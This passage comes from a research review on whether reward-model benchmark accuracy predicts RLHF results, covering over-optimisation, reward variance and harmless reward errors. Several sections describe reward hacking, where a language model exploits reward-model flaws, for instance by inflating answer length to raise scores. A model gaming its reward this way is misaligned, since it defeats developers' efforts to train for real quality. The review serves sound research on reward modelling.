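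This is weak evidence that RM-Bench is the better predictor. Both p-values match a sample of twelve, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task, and results from the same reward model are not independent. With four independent points, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because code answers tend to share one style. Such choices, even when there is a reason for them, can make a correlation look stronger by chance.

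Results from the same four models suggest that style bias passes from a reward model to the language model it trains. Liu and colleagues scored the language models on an automatic chat test with and without a correction for length and Markdown. The higher the reward model's Hard accuracy in chat, the less its language model's score fell with the correction.

Larger studies support the idea that a test should resemble the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a Tulu model with 17 reward models and measured its cultural awareness in several languages. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, the translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. Ma and colleagues likewise report that, for personalised answers, their test predicts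 the results of both best-of-N sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks.

Checking a generative reward model's reasons may also help predict the results of RLHF. In *R-Align* (2026), reward models' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with those results, depending on the benchmark. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, a score that counted correct verdicts only when the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95. The models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, so accuracy could hardly have distinguished them.

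### Over-optimisation

An accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers, while RLHF keeps shifting the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The language model can therefore start producing answers unlike those in the test, and the reward model may be much less accurate on them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judges. True quality at first rose with the square root of the new model's distance from the starting model, then levelled off or fell, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Researchers call the decline over-optimisation or reward hacking.

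In the mildest form of the problem, a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse this case with normal distributions for both. If quality has variance $\sigma_r^2$ and noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the share of any gain in score that reflects a real gain in quality is

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

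where $a$ is pairwise accuracy on randomly drawn answers.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 98% |

In this idealised case, a more accurate reward model is always better. Quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

Real errors do more harm than random ones because they follow patterns. Suppose two reward models are both right on 80% of pairs. One makes its mistakes at random, and the other makes them whenever the worse answer is longer. Training with the second can easily teach a language model to write longer answers, whereas random mistakes give it no pattern to learn.

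Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models, each trained on data with a different share of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and measured what share of the possible improvement a language model achieved when optimised against one of the others. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. But reward models of similar accuracy could lead to very different outcomes. Under one standard, true quality hardly declined as optimisation went on, while under another it fell with nearly every reward model.

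In the same study, accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones best predicted performance with best-of-N sampling, while accuracy at telling excellent answers from middling ones best predicted performance with PPO. This is presumably because PPO moves the language model further towards the top of the quality scale. Most benchmarks pair a good answer with a clearly faulty one, so they provide little information about accuracy at the top of the scale.

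*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) shows over-optimisation in practice. It trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with reward models of several sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, rewards rose largely because the answers got longer. With the 72-billion-parameter one, length stayed much more stable, and the language model did better on a style-corrected chat test and scored about 3% higher on a maths competition. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were better overall, but resistance to this kind of exploitation mattered more. NVIDIA also cited this resistance as its reason for building a 550-billion-parameter reward model.

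Developers can limit the damage by stopping early, and Aouad and colleagues ask how early. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of preference pairs behind the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Doubling the data therefore justifies at most about 0.7 more units of divergence. Best-of-16 sampling uses 1.8 units and best-of-32 uses 2.5.

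Experiments tested the formula by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and training smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its judgements. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.99. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and either formula implies steeply diminishing returns. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, so the rule still needs to be tested in full RLHF.

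### Reward variance

Two reward models can rank every answer identically and still differ greatly in how fast a language model learns from them. In a simplified version of RLHF, each update changes the log-odds of an answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the language model writes the answer, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average score of the language model's answers. If all the answers it is likely to write have nearly the same score, every term is small and it hardly changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of those scores from their mean.

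Take four possible answers to one prompt, and two reward models that both put them in the right order.

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Nonsense | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both reward models are 100% accurate and use the same range of scores. Suppose a capable language model writes each of the first three answers a third of the time, so it never writes nonsense. Its reward variance is 0.167 with A and 0.007 with B. The first update pushes it towards the excellent answer five times as hard with A (⅓ × 0.5) as with B (⅓ × 0.1).

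A weaker language model might write fair answers half the time and nonsense the other half. Its rewards would have a variance of 0.25 under A and 0.81 under B, so B would be the better choice for training it. Which reward model ranks higher therefore depends on the language model being trained.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. For the capable model, the variance is 25 times lower with B, so this minimum time is about three times longer. The bound applies to ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Their proof that an inaccurate reward model can beat a perfect one also assumes that each answer's probability can change independently.

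The researchers treated ArmoRM's scores as the true measure of quality and trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with several reward models. They gave one of these perfect accuracy by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Pythia improved much more slowly with it than with reward models that were right on only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the less accurate reward models worked better than ArmoRM. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped producing gains sooner, and true quality sometimes fell.

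After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. This shows that the correlation can be negative, but not that it typically is, because the figure includes the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to make their point.

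Variance alone is also a poor guide to which reward model will train the best language model. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest reward variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own scores the most. But true quality did not improve to match, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model, and it was not always the most accurate one.

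In the first experiment, accuracy also depended on which language model wrote the test answers. A reward model trained only on answers from models other than Pythia was right on 76% of pairs from those models but on 59% of pairs written by Pythia. Reward models with this gap trained language models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found less benefit from matching the test pairs to the language model being trained. Pairs written by that model did not consistently predict its results better than RewardBench's own pairs.

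### Harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some have little or no effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies two harmless kinds. Training generally makes an answer less likely if it scores below the language model's current average, whatever its exact score, so a mistake in that score rarely matters unless the answer was actually one of the best. A wrong score for an answer that the language model almost never writes also has little influence, because the size of the update depends on the answer's probability.

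Some errors even speed up learning. In one example, the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the language model writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62.

| Reward for the mediocre answer | Push towards the best answer | Push towards the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.016 | 0.284 |
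| −1 (wrong) | 0.020 | −0.004 |

With correct rewards, training pushes the language model towards the mediocre answer about 18 times as strongly as towards the best one. The model soon writes little else, and its average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer's reward is then only 0.2 above the average, and that answer is still rare, so progress almost stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the language model moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough. The benefit shrinks or disappears when the two answers are similar, because learning to write one then helps the model write the other.

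The effect also appears outside this simplified setting. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules at once, such as starting with a verb. When one rule was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both.

They then built a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the language model's average. They compared it with ordinary accuracy on 13 reward models, each used to train four small language models, again with ArmoRM as the true standard. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in quality better, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so allowing for harmless errors solves only a small part of the problem.

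### What accuracy is still good for

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, because it always picks the best available answer, no matter how narrowly it scores that answer above the others. The correlations of 0.87 and 0.75 suggest that accuracy and best-of-N performance are also linked for imperfect reward models.

For RLHF, accuracy is more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for ranking good ones. Malik and colleagues call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good results. Several of the weak correlations come from studies that compared only strong reward models, such as the nine leading models that Frick and colleagues tested, and would probably have been higher if those studies had included some bad ones. Razin and colleagues found that training with a more accurate reward model typically reaches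 a given level of true quality with less drift from the starting model, which leaves less room for over-optimisation.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model with the method and data behind a high-scoring one, starting from the language model they want to improve, instead of downloading the finished reward model. Developers can't do this with Skywork-Reward-V2 because its preference pairs are not public. It also came out too late for the training experiments in PPE, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so those experiments can't show whether its higher accuracy leads to better language models.
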